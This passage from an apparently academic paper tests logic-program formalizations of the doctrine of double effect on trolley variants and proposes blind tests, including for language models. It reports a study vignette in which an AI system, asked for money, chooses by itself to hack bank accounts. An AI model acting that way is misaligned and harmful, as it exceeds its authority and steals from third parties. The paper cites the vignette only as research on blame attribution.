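The smart home described by Dennis and Fisher comes closer to a blind test. Its programmers also had an answer in mind, but they were not fitting the model to a famous dilemma, and they were surprised when the program ruled out the evacuation.

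### Moving the crash rule to other cases

A *transfer test* checks whether rules written for one case give sensible results in another. HERA's causal models contain little that can be transferred, because the modeller writes new equations for every dilemma. The 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues is more suitable, since they wanted a general description of the world that a programmer could reuse. They ran it only on the switch and push cases, but we can try its rules on the other cases by hand.

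The rule to transfer is the one for `crash`, under which anybody the trolley hits both dies and stops it.

For Loop Track, we add a rule that takes the trolley from the end of the side track back to the main track, just before the five. The man stands on `side(3)`. If Ned throws the switch, the trolley crashes into him there and goes no further. The program can derive

`prevents(crash(group2, side(3)), crash(group1, main(4)))`

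where `group2` is the man and `group1` is the five. One undesirable event has prevented another, so the program forbids Ned to throw the switch, as double effect does.

For Man-in-front, we keep all of this and put a heavy object on `side(4)`, behind the man. The trolley still hits the man on `side(3)` and never reaches the object. The program derives the same fact about prevention and forbids Oscar from throwing the switch, although double effect permits this and 72% of the public did too.

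Drop Man and Collapse Bridge each need a new action. In Drop Man, the action moves the man from the bridge to the track, as pushing did, and the program forbids it for the same reason. In Collapse Bridge, the man dies in the fall and his body lands in the wreckage. The crash rule doesn't require its victims to be alive, so the program can treat the trolley hitting his body as another fatal crash, and one that saves the five. Whether it does so depends on which event the programmer puts first:

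| Case | What the unchanged crash rule implies | Verdict | Verdict under double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop Track | The crash with the man saves the five | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Man-in-front | The crash with the man saves the five, and the object does nothing | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Drop Man | The crash with the man saves the five | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Collapse Bridge | The crash with the body saves the five, unless the wreckage has priority | Forbidden, or permitted if the wreckage has priority | Permitted |

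The error in Man-in-front comes from the program's physics, not its means test. If every human body could stop a trolley, the man really would save the five. Berreby and colleagues wrote the physics that way for a scene where it made no difference that the man on the side track also stopped the trolley. We can correct it by adding a second kind of crash for lighter people, after which the trolley runs on and hits the object. The program then permits Oscar to throw the switch, but the programmer has to decide whether the man is too light to stop the trolley.

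A but-for test would have given the expected verdict even with the faulty physics. If we remove the collision with the man, the trolley hits the object and the five still live, so the collision counts as a side effect. The two kinds of program would disagree if the man in front were heavy enough to stop the trolley by himself, and did. A program that follows the actual chain of events would classify his body as the means, while one that uses a simple but-for test would not, because the object would have stopped the trolley anyway.

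### Whose verdicts should count?

Whether a program handles Loop Track correctly depends on whose judgments are used as the standard. Pereira and Saptawijaya report in a table that the public considers turning the trolley impermissible, but they also cite Otsuka's remark that most moral philosophers think it permissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list it among the actions that both philosophers and empirical studies find permissible, and use the case to introduce triple effect. A program that forbids turning the trolley therefore meets the first paper's standard but not the second's.

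ACORDA can give either answer, since the programmer only has to replace the definition of intentional killing. This shows that the language can express both doctrines, but it also means that no verdict on Loop Track could be evidence against the system.

The right standard for a formalization depends on its purpose. If it is meant to predict people's judgments, reducing their responses to a single majority verdict discards most of the data. A model that labels both Footbridge and Loop Track "forbidden" treats 11% and 56% as the same result. A better model would predict the share of people who permit the action in each case, or at least which of two cases more people will permit. If the formalization is meant to guide a machine, a survey can't settle whether an action is right, just as it can't for a person.

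A formalization may also aim to state the doctrine accurately. The public is the wrong judge of that, because most people have never heard of the doctrine and may weigh other things, such as physical contact. We should instead ask people who know the doctrine well which harms are means and which are side effects. Philosophers who reject double effect can still answer, because we aren't asking whether they would permit the action.

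Even if public opinion were the right standard for people, it might not carry over to machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a 2015 finding by Bertram Malle and colleagues that people reading about a moral dilemma blamed a robot more than a human for not making the utilitarian choice. If the same holds for Hank's switch, people would blame a robot more than Hank for leaving it alone. But in other studies the paper reviews, people blamed humans and AI systems about equally in healthcare, and blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision in an agricultural story. We therefore can't turn judgements about people into judgements about robots by adding a fixed correction.

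Carro and Lagnado's own experiments concern a story in which a user asks an AI system for money and the system hacks bank accounts to get it. In one version the user also orders the hacking, and in another the system chooses it. About 160 people took part across these and a third version, rating each party's blame from 0 to 100:

| Who chose the hacking | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
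|---|---|---|
| The user | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The AI system | 49.7 | 73.7 |

In both versions, the system commits the theft as a means to getting the money, but the versions differ in who chose that means. The four main formalisms cannot represent this difference because they test one agent's action against that agent's own goal. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, people consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even where both had performed the same action. However, these are ratings of blame and causation, and someone might blame a robot less than a human for an action they consider equally impermissible for both.

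### A better test

A fairer test would separate the people who encode a story from those who know the answer. One group would write pairs of stories that differ only in whether the harm is a means. A second group, not told the purpose of the pairs or the expected verdicts, would follow written instructions to translate each story into the formal language and submit their encodings before running the program. A third group would ask the public, or experts on the doctrine, to judge the same stories. The developers could use some of the stories while building the system, but the rest would have to stay hidden until the end.

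Several people should encode each story independently, because the level of detail in an encoding can change the verdict, as it does when HERA evaluates Footbridge. If eight of ten encoders used one variable for the collision and the death, and two used separate variables, the testers would report that HERA forbade the push in eight encodings and permitted it in two. The testers could also split or merge variables themselves and record how often the verdict changed.

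The test stories should also come from settings other than railways. Cushman and colleagues' six pairs are a useful start, since they include stories about a speedboat, a fire, a chemical and a shark. Medical stories would be particularly revealing, because DCEC's deletion test handles both of its trolley cases correctly, but a single story about a drug that causes nausea would have exposed the test's weakness.

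Two of Cushman and colleagues' six pairs had an effect size of only 0.15, so a new study of human judgments would need about 350 people rating both stories to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. It should also include people who speak languages other than English. *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, by Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, reports effects of this kind in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. Any formal system should have to do better on the hidden stories than the simple rules about contact and new threats.

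Berreby and colleagues planned to have their program generate new dilemmas from its own description of the world. Each dilemma would be encoded before anybody knew what people thought of it, so the modeller could not adjust the facts to suit the verdict. A writer could then turn it into an ordinary story. The method would not reveal a fault in the description itself, such as the rule that anybody can stop a trolley, unless readers of the stories were free to object that trolleys don't work that way.

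Unfamiliar stories are even more important for testing language models than for testing logic programs, because the text used to train language models contains many discussions of trolley cases. A model that forbids pushing the man from the footbridge may only be repeating the usual answer. A tester could instead use two new stories with the same people, numbers and action that differ only in whether the harm helps bring about the good. The tester should also reword each story several times, since a change in the model's answer could otherwise be due to the wording.
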